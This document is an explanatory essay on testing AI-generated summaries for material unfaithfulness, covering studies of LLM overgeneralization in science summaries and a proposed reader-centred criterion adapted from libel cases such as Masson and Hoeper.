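An entailment check should catch a summary that strengthens a claim. "Smith is suspected of theft" can be true when Smith is innocent, so it does not entail "Smith stole the money". Likewise, "the drug may cause headaches" does not entail "the drug causes headaches".

Whether a broader claim follows depends on how many people or things it covers. If some patients over 65 improved, then some patients improved. But if *all* patients over 65 improved, it does not follow that all patients did. With *P* for "is a patient", *O* for "is over 65" and *I* for "improved":

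*∃x (P(x) ∧ O(x) ∧ I(x))* entails *∃x (P(x) ∧ I(x))*

*∀x (P(x) ∧ O(x) → I(x))* does not entail *∀x (P(x) → I(x))*

A summary can make a percentage false by leaving out the group, place or period it covers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a financial text reporting that use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region during one quarter. A summary that reports only a 12% rise in use could be false, since use may have fallen elsewhere.

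Many scientific claims are harder to classify because they don't specify a quantity. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" could be about some, most or all people who take them. Linguists call such sentences *generics*. Whether a trial's results entail a generic depends on how broadly the checker reads the generic, and an NLI model's score doesn't show which reading the model used.

A weakened claim usually passes an entailment check. If a leaflet warns that a medicine *will* harm an unborn baby, it follows that the medicine *may* do so. A pregnant patient who reads only the weaker warning might decide to take the risk. Narrowing a warning can be just as dangerous. "Nobody under 18 should take this" entails "Nobody under 12 should take this", but the second version would mislead the parent of a 15-year-old.

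A checker could detect these changes by also testing whether the summary's warning entails the leaflet's. The weaker warning would fail that test, but so would many harmless simplifications, so someone would still have to decide which differences matter to the reader. Libel cases offer little help with weakened accusations, because people rarely sue over a report that softens an accusation against them.

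### How often models broaden scientific findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on scope. The study collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of them based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Two researchers recorded whether each text contained any of three kinds of broad conclusion: a generic claim, a finding stated in the present tense, or a recommendation to act. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, with good agreement.

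For the 100 medical abstracts, these are the numbers of texts with at least one broad conclusion. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
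| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

In 14% to 71% of cases with the simple prompt, these six models introduced a broad conclusion that the abstract lacked. They made the opposite change in only 2% to 5%.

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, seemed to help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

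Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with human experts, using summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which publishes short summaries of medical research for doctors. The experts' summaries of 100 full articles were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds ratios exaggerate differences between common events, so this doesn't mean that nearly five times as many of the models' summaries had a broad conclusion. In the table, for example, LLaMA 3.3 has about four and a half times as many broad texts as the original abstracts, but the study's odds ratio for that comparison is 39. The human summaries also set a high standard because experts wrote them for other experts, and summaries from a university press office might have been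 broader.

Peters and Chin-Yee describe the Claude models as not significantly different from the abstracts. This is weak evidence that the models matched the abstracts, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad texts and the sample may have been too small to confirm the difference. They also report that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. They tested the newest models in March 2025, so the rates may not apply to the models of late 2026.

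It is unclear how many of these changes were material. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It dropped the dose, the comparison and the time limit, and added a conclusion about safety, which could easily mislead a doctor. In another case, DeepSeek only changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, and kept the restriction to adults with obesity. The study counts both as overgeneralisations, though the second would mislead few readers.

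Human authors also broaden their findings. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that in 52.5% of papers evaluating AI, the abstract generalizes from a result about a particular model to AI as a whole. An AI summary that repeats such a claim is faithful to the abstract, but a model with the full paper can do better by naming the system the researchers tested.

### Whether readers notice a change of tense

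In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording affects what people understand. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

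Across all groups, the past tense lowered the ratings by 0.36 points and hedging lowered them by 0.30. These effects are real but modest, which suggests that a change of tense alone is often immaterial. The past tense affected laypeople's ratings less than those of psychologists and biomedical researchers, and an earlier study of laypeople had found no effect.

It therefore matters who the reasonable reader is. Laypeople rated generics as applying more widely than psychologists did (by 0.32 points) and than biomedical researchers did (by 0.48). A scientist checking a summary might accept "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" as shorthand for a result with known limits, while a patient might take it to apply to nearly everyone. A summary meant for patients needs to be judged by what patients would understand.

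The chatbots read the claims even more broadly than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher, and both gaps were larger for past-tense claims. An LLM judge that treats "reduced" as almost as general as "reduces" may not flag a summary that replaces one with the other. This is only a possible explanation for missed errors, because Peters and colleagues asked the models to rate single sentences, not to compare summaries with sources.

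When asked how best to report a typical positive result, 6% of human participants chose an unqualified generalization such as "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that". ChatGPT-5 chose the generalization 52% of the time. DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of the human participants.

### How well checkers catch these errors

There is little direct evidence on detecting claims that a summary has made stronger or broader. In the clinical-trial summaries that Williams tested, the entailment score did not help identify unsupported claims. These would include strengthened or broadened findings, but the annotator did not count them separately.

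Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, recorded the types of error in more detail. They asked GPT-5.4 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four retrieval methods, then reviewed every claim that the checker had initially rejected. After grouping repeated claims, they had 59 errors that a doctor confirmed:

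| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold, such as a wrong cut-off or dose | 25 | 42.4% |
| Strength or logic of a recommendation | 14 | 23.7% |
| Class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Population too broad or too narrow | 6 | 10.2% |
| Content attributed to the wrong part of a guideline | 6 | 10.2% |

The middle three rows cover 28 of the 59 errors, so nearly half were about how strong a recommendation was, how good its evidence was, or whom it covered. A typical strength error turned "should be considered" into "is recommended".

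However, GPT-5.4 wrote these answers from memory rather than summarizing the guideline. Its instructions not to hedge may also have encouraged the strength errors. A model given the guideline might make fewer or different mistakes.

The checker was unreliable. Depending on the retrieval method, only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims it rejected were genuine errors. A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These detection rates are probably too high, because the 59 include only errors that the checker caught at least once. Masimov and colleagues don't give separate rates for each type of error, so the rate for changes in a claim's strength may be higher or lower.

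A stronger judge, GPT-5.4, helped only partly. Given the same passages, it also rejected 82% of the genuine errors, but it repeated 113 of the small checker's 235 false alarms. The passages may have caused some of those false alarms, since a recommendation can look wrong if the retrieved text concerns a different group of patients.

Without seeing the models' verdicts, the doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five errors. One raised a recommendation from Class IIa to the stronger Class I, and another broadened the eligibility rule for low-risk exercise. Adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). They think a program that directly compared each claim's numbers and recommendation verbs with the guideline's would have caught four of the five errors. They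 came up with this check after seeing the errors, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

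## Turning the legal test into a criterion for AI summaries

A doctor who reads "is recommended" where the guideline said "should be considered" may treat a patient differently. Nobody's reputation suffers, so libel law would ignore the change. But the comparison that courts make, between what readers would understand from two texts, would still detect it. To use that comparison for summaries, we need to replace damage to reputation with something that matters to the person reading. This is one way to do it:

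> A summary is materially unfaithful if reading it instead of the source would change a reasonable reader's answer to at least one question that matters to the reader's stated purpose.

This criterion is a reconstruction, not a rule that any court has adopted. It keeps the comparison in *Masson* but changes which differences count.

### From reputation to decisions

The best legal support for that change is *Air Wisconsin Airlines Corp. v. Hoeper*, a 2014 U.S. Supreme Court decision (reproduced by FindLaw). In December 2004, the pilot William Hoeper had a last chance to qualify on a new type of aircraft. He did badly in the simulator, tossed his headset, swore, and accused the instructor of "railroading the situation". The airline was about to fire him, and he belonged to a federal programme that lets pilots carry guns on duty.

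A manager phoned the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that assesses threats to air travel. The jury found that the manager said Hoeper "may be armed", that the airline was worried about his "mental stability", and that an unstable pilot "was terminated today". Officers took Hoeper off his flight home and searched him. He sued for defamation in Colorado and won nearly $1.2 million.

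Federal law protects airlines that report suspicious behaviour unless they know the report is false or are reckless about its truth. The Supreme Court held that the falsehood must also be material. It used the test from *Masson*, with a security officer as the imagined reader. An error was material only if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable officer would "consider it important in determining a response". The Court cited an earlier case about what companies must tell shareholders before a vote, which also defined materiality by the decision someone had to make.

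Under this test, "terminated today" was a harmless error. Air Wisconsin fired Hoeper the next day, but no reasonable officer would care whether an angry and possibly armed man had just lost his job or knew he was about to lose it.

A footnote shows how much the purpose matters. Suppose a caller tells the TSA, "My adulterous husband is carrying a gun onto a flight." If the husband has been faithful, "adulterous" is a material error in a libel case, but not for TSA officers, who need to know about the gun. A wrong flight number wouldn't hurt the husband's reputation, but it would lead officers to search the wrong plane.

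Hoeper did not have to prove what the TSA would have done with an accurate report. A criterion for summaries should likewise not require proof that a summary changed the reader's final decision. Otherwise, no error could make a summary unfaithful if the reader's mind was already made up.

*Hoeper* supports the criterion only by analogy. The Court was interpreting a statute on airline security, and it called the security question and the libel question "very different inquiries". But the case shows that the comparison in *Masson* can be used when reputation is not at issue, as long as somebody specifies who is reading and why.

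### The criterion as a formula

Let *X* be the source, *S* the summary and *r* the reader. *Q* is the set of questions that matter to the reader's purpose, and each question *q* has a weight *w(q)* between 0 and 1. The reader would answer *aᵣ(q, X)* after reading only the source and *aᵣ(q, S)* after reading only the summary. The function *d* measures how far apart the two answers are, from 0 to 1. Then:

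*M = max over q in Q of w(q) × d(aᵣ(q, X), aᵣ(q, S))*

The summary is materially unfaithful if *M ≥ τ*, where *τ* is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

The formula uses the largest difference instead of the average because getting nine other answers right doesn't help a patient who gets the dose wrong. Several small errors can also mislead a reader together even if none would alone. To catch this, *Q* can include a general question about the decision, such as "Does this treatment sound worth trying?"

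A missing answer in a summary is usually less serious than a wrong one, because readers who know what they are missing can look it up. In the example below, *d* is therefore 1 if the answers conflict, 0.3 if the source answers the question but the summary leaves the reader unable to tell, and 0 if the answers agree. It is also 1 if the source leaves the question open but the summary seems to settle it. If *d* were 1 for every missing answer, hardly any short summary would pass.

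An evaluation would go like this:

1. Choose the reader and the purpose. If many kinds of people will read the summary, choose several and repeat the remaining steps for each.
2. Before looking at the summary, write the questions that this reader would want the source to answer, and weight them. Ask what the source reports, so that a summary can openly correct a mistake in it without failing.
3. Give the summary to one group of people and the source to another. Both groups answer the questions and note anything else they learned that would affect their decision.
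4. Add questions about anything important in those notes that the list missed, such as a side effect that the model invented, and have both groups answer them.
5. Score each difference, multiply it by the question's weight, and compare the largest result with the threshold.

The groups must be separate so that nobody who reads the summary already knows the source. Language models could replace both groups, as they did in the study of misleading news previews, if people checked a sample of the models' answers.

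### Three summaries of one drug trial

Everything in this example is invented, including the scores. Here is the source, an abstract of a drug trial:

> We gave 400 people over 65 with insomnia either a new sleeping pill or a placebo for eight weeks, with 200 people in each group. Those on the pill slept 34 minutes longer a night on average. Twenty people on the pill had a fall, compared with eight on the placebo.

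Three models each write a three-sentence summary. The middle sentence is always "Those on the pill slept 34 minutes longer a night on average." The other two sentences differ:

| Summary | First sentence | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | "A trial tested a new sleeping pill on 420 people over 65 with insomnia." | "More people fell on the pill than on the placebo." |
| B | "A trial tested a new sleeping pill on 400 people over 65 with insomnia." | "Some people in both groups had a fall." |
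| C | "A trial tested a new sleeping pill on adults of all ages with insomnia." | "More people fell on the pill than on the placebo." |

The reader is a 72-year-old with insomnia who is deciding whether to ask a doctor about the pill. The threshold is 0.5, and these are the questions:

| Question | Weight | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Did more people fall on the pill than on the placebo? | 1.0 | Yes |
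| Did people on the pill sleep longer? | 1.0 | Yes |
| Did the trial include people my age? | 0.8 | Yes |
| How many people took part? | 0.1 | 400 |

Summary A gets only the number of participants wrong, so its score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

Summary B is accurate in what it says about the falls, but many readers will assume that falls were about equally common in the two groups. Suppose 70% of readers answer "no" to the first question and 30% say they can't tell. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, and the weight is 1, so the summary's score is 0.79.

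Summary C is wrong about who took part, but this reader would correctly conclude that the trial included people in their seventies. The only difference for this reader is the missing number of participants, which gives a score of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. For a 30-year-old with the same questions and weights, the answer about age changes from "no" to "yes", so the score is 0.8.

For the entailment check, suppose an NLI model gives each supported sentence 0.97 and each unsupported one 0.05, and that the developer rejects any summary with an average below 0.8. These are the results:

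| Summary | Average entailment | All-sentences rule | Criterion, 72-year-old | Criterion, 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66, fails | 0, fails | 0.10, passes | 0.10, passes |
| B | 0.97, passes | 1, passes | 0.79, fails | 0.79, fails |
| C | 0.66, fails | 0, fails | 0.03, passes | 0.80, fails |

For the 72-year-old, the criterion gives the opposite result from the other two methods on all three summaries. The other methods accept only Summary B, which is the most dangerous for this reader.

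With these values, summary B fails if at least 29% of readers wrongly take the sentence about falls to mean that falls were about equally common. Two checkers could therefore disagree a lot about this share and still both reject the summary.

The criterion tests whether an error matters to a particular reader, so summary C can pass for some readers even though it contains a false statement. Developers who want to count false statements should keep using entailment, which easily detects this one. If summary C is for the general public, it should fail, because the 30-year-old is one of its readers. Similarly, summary A should fail for a statistician who plans to combine this trial with others and needs the number of participants.

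### Question-answering metrics and severity tiers

Question-answering metrics are the closest automatic methods to this criterion. A program generates questions about the source or the summary, a model answers them from each text, and the program compares the answers. The comparison can reveal unsupported claims when the questions are about the summary, and omissions when they are about the source.

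These metrics typically use questions about names, numbers and other details, chosen without considering why anyone is reading. For summary B, a program might generate the question "Who had a fall?" and get the answer "people in both groups" from both texts. It would detect the problem only with a question about which group had more falls. So the criterion depends heavily on who writes the questions.

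Experts can sometimes write the questions in advance. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that summarises the records of heart-failure patients by answering a fixed set of questions about managing the disease. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts faster without becoming less accurate. The researchers used the questions to write summaries, but a similar list could test summaries from another system. The same list could be used for thousands of patients, so the criterion would take much less work to apply.

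Severity tiers are another way to give some errors more weight. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, tested how well models transcribe handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. They sorted the entries that models had made up into three tiers:

- Invented drugs and wrong active ingredients, which can directly harm a patient.
- Invented clinical details, such as a lab test that the doctor never ordered, which are misleading.
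- Invented administrative details, such as a clinic's name, which are "wrong, not dangerous".

The benchmark has a separate error count for each tier. Somil and colleagues argue that with a single rate, an invented drug would count the same as an invented address, and readers could not tell whether the rate came from a handful of errors or many.

The tiers are easier to apply than the criterion because a checker only needs to know which field an entry belongs to. But they cover only fabrications. If a model misread "every twelve hours" as "every two hours" for a drug on the prescription, it would lose marks for correctness, but the mistake wouldn't appear in the tier for dangerous fabrications. Under the criterion, "How often should I take this?" has the same high weight whether the model invented, misread or omitted the answer.

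### Experiments on what readers decide

Most studies of AI summaries only ask people to rate them. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a study of summaries of medical guidance on knee rehabilitation, for example, collected ratings but did not test whether the summaries led to good decisions. A few recent experiments have measured what readers say they would do.

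One of them, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), compared a source with its summary, as the criterion requires. Participants read either a product review or an AI summary of it. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and in 52% after reading the review. The paper and the university both describe this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points.

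The researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the review's tone, so the average effect of a summary is probably much smaller and might even be in the opposite direction. In an earlier version of the research, the most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary. Most of the models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5.

Alessa and colleagues found that 26.42% of summaries changed the source's tone, across all the models and texts they tested. The earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes how they detected these changes. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text positive, neutral or negative, and any mismatch between a source and its summary counted as a change. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the summaries were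 materially unfaithful.

In one example, a reviewer likes a tablet's apps and price but complains about its storage and battery, and is returning it. The summary mentions the apps, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. This change of tone may not matter much, because a shopper would learn from either text that the reviewer was returning the tablet.

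Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a slanted summary affects shoppers in *First Impressions*. In this preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash. They first read the seller's description of each product. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the others read the reviews before the summary. Everyone rated the product again after each step.

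On average, the summary shifted people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in the direction of its slant, and their intention to buy by 0.61 points, both on five-point scales. Negative summaries had more effect, especially when people saw them before the reviews. The study's regression estimates imply these shifts in attitude:

| | Summary shown before reviews | Summary shown after reviews |
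|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 points lower | 0.6 points lower |
| Positive summary | 0.3 points higher | 0.2 points higher |

The sellers' descriptions may have left positive summaries less room to improve people's opinions. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, but someone who reads only the summary can't make that correction.

Wang and colleagues slanted the summaries by hand, reversing the judgements in Amazon's real ones, so the results don't show how often models slant summaries on their own. The most useful finding for testing the criterion is that participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Asking readers whether a summary misled them therefore won't work, and an evaluator has to compare the answers of separate groups.

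Search summaries seem to have smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits or harms, and others had none. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also had a slightly smaller effect on behaviour and policy views, reducing people's intentions to act and their support for related policies, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either.

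This is good evidence that summaries can persuade people, but weaker evidence that they mislead them, because a faithful summary of an alarming report should also alarm its readers. To find out how often summaries materially change their sources, researchers would need to take a random sample of summaries and compare the answers of people who read them with those of people who read the sources, which none of these experiments did.

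### Testing the argument

The case for the criterion rests on five premises:

1. A summary changes its source's meaning if it changes what readers understand.
2. The changes that matter are the ones that bear on the reader's purpose.
3. Checkers can tell what a reasonable reader would understand.
4. Somebody can set a defensible threshold.
5. Small differences are as excusable in a model's summary as in a person's.

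Some researchers already define AI deception by its effect on readers, much as the legal test does. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) treats deception as inducing false beliefs, whether or not the system intends to. This avoids having to decide whether a language model can intend anything.

But actual readers may differ from the reasonable reader. Xu and colleagues found that summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more. Skill doesn't always prevent misunderstanding either. According to the survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), Etkin and colleagues found that people with strong reading comprehension understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summaries left out important details. In *ReLay* (2026), which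 tested how well 50 people understood plain-language summaries of research, neither education nor health literacy predicted their scores, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

A court needs an imagined "reasonable reader" because it has to decide what a publisher can fairly be held responsible for. A developer can instead test a summary on the people who will use it. If a third of patients misread a dose, the summary needs rewriting, even if a judge would call those patients careless. Developers can still use the reasonable reader when testing isn't practical, and to dismiss misreadings that hardly anyone would make.

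A test based on sting would miss flattering errors because they damage nobody's reputation. It would excuse a summary that made a bad headset sound good, even though the buyer would lose money. This is a realistic worry. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, discuss a bias towards positivity in AI summaries of consumer reviews. The criterion avoids the problem because *d* measures how far an answer has moved in either direction.

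Dropping reputation from the test creates the opposite problem. The word "adulterous" makes no difference to a security officer, so a summary that invented it would pass even though it defames the husband. McCann and Chavez-Salinas's concern about errors that make a person look more culpable applies here too. The best solution is to add a question about how the summary portrays each person, and to weight it heavily whatever the reader's purpose. For accusations, the answers could be Chase levels.

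People checking summaries may disagree about whether a change is material, as the justices did in *Hoeper*. All nine accepted the same definition of materiality, but they split six to three when they applied it to the manager's remark about mental stability. The majority saw no material difference between saying that Hoeper had blown up at work and calling him unstable. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought a jury could see a large difference, because "millions of perfectly harmless air travelers" have lost their tempers. White had complained that the test in *Masson* was hard to manage, and raters working alone on FaithBench sometimes agreed no better than chance.

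More specific questions should make readers' answers more consistent. In Somil and colleagues' study, the two people who transcribed each prescription gave exactly matching answers 96% of the time, though copying a field is much easier than judging an implication. Developers can also estimate how much of a difference is noise by giving the same source to two groups of readers and comparing their answers. A summary should fail only if its readers' answers differ from those of the source's readers by clearly more than the two groups' answers differ from each other.

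A developer can test how security officers would react, whereas the justices had to guess. Half of a group of officers could read that a pilot "blew up" and the other half that he was "mentally unstable", and then each officer could say how they would respond. People would still disagree about the weights, but the disagreement would be visible.

Setting the threshold is a value choice that no fact about the texts can settle. In the drug example, summary A would fail for both readers with a threshold of 0.05, and none of the summaries would fail for either reader at 0.85. The weights and the 0.3 for missing answers are value choices too.

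This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to the alternatives. The developer also chooses the cut-off for an entailment score, and the all-sentences rule rests on a value judgment that every error is equally serious. The threshold should be stricter, and therefore lower, for medical leaflets than for film reviews, because mistakes in leaflets do more harm. Developers should publish the threshold before they see the results, so that they can't adjust it until their model passes. For medical summaries, patients and doctors should have a say in the weights, since they bear the consequences.

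A difference too small to matter in one summary can matter across millions. Suppose a million people each read a summary that makes a product sound slightly better than its reviews do, and one in a hundred buys it as a result. That adds 10,000 sales, even if every summary is below the threshold for a material change.

Something like this may already be happening. Zhai and Ching (2026) studied Amazon's review summaries in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* and argue that fake reviews resemble each other more than real ones do, so a system that looks for common themes gives them too much influence. After Amazon introduced the summaries, sellers who manipulated their reviews improved their sales rank significantly more than their competitors. The study identified products with fake reviews indirectly.

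Judging summaries one at a time can't solve this problem, so the criterion needs a second check. Suppose readers rate how good a product sounds from 1 to 5, and *v* is that rating. For *n* summaries, the average tilt is:

*T = (1/n) × Σᵢ [v(Sᵢ) − v(Xᵢ)]*

*T* will be close to 0 if a model exaggerates about as often as it understates, and positive if it consistently describes products too favorably, even when no single summary fails. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that definitions ignoring intent can blur the difference between random and systematic falsehoods, a weakness that *T* also addresses. A large *T* shows that the errors tend in one direction, but not what causes them. Individual errors can still do harm when the average is near 0, so developers need to check each summary as well as *T*.

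Courts excuse trivial inaccuracies because readers still get the right idea. That reason applies equally to a model's summaries. But libel law also excuses some serious errors, because people would say less if they feared being sued over every mistake. McCann and Chavez-Salinas accept that freedom of expression might not survive in fast-moving media if the law did not tolerate honest mistakes.

The majority in *Hoeper* relied on both reasons. It wanted airlines to have "breathing space" to report threats, and it said that baggage handlers and flight attendants should not face financial ruin for choosing the wrong words in an emergency. This probably helped the phrase "mental stability" pass the legal test.

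Unlike an airline, a model summarising the instructor's account isn't deterred by the risk of lawsuits, and it can usually revise a sentence in seconds. A summary that says the pilot is mentally unstable when the source says he blew up should fail if officers would respond differently to the two descriptions, even though the airline won its case.

Developers might respond to a strict criterion by making summaries longer and more cautious, or by refusing to summarise difficult texts, and readers would lose something useful. That is a good reason to tolerate small errors, but how much error to tolerate should depend on what helps readers. A court deciding whether to award damages would also have to consider developers' legal interests as publishers, but a developer that uses the criterion to test its model faces no damages when a summary fails and only has to fix the problem.
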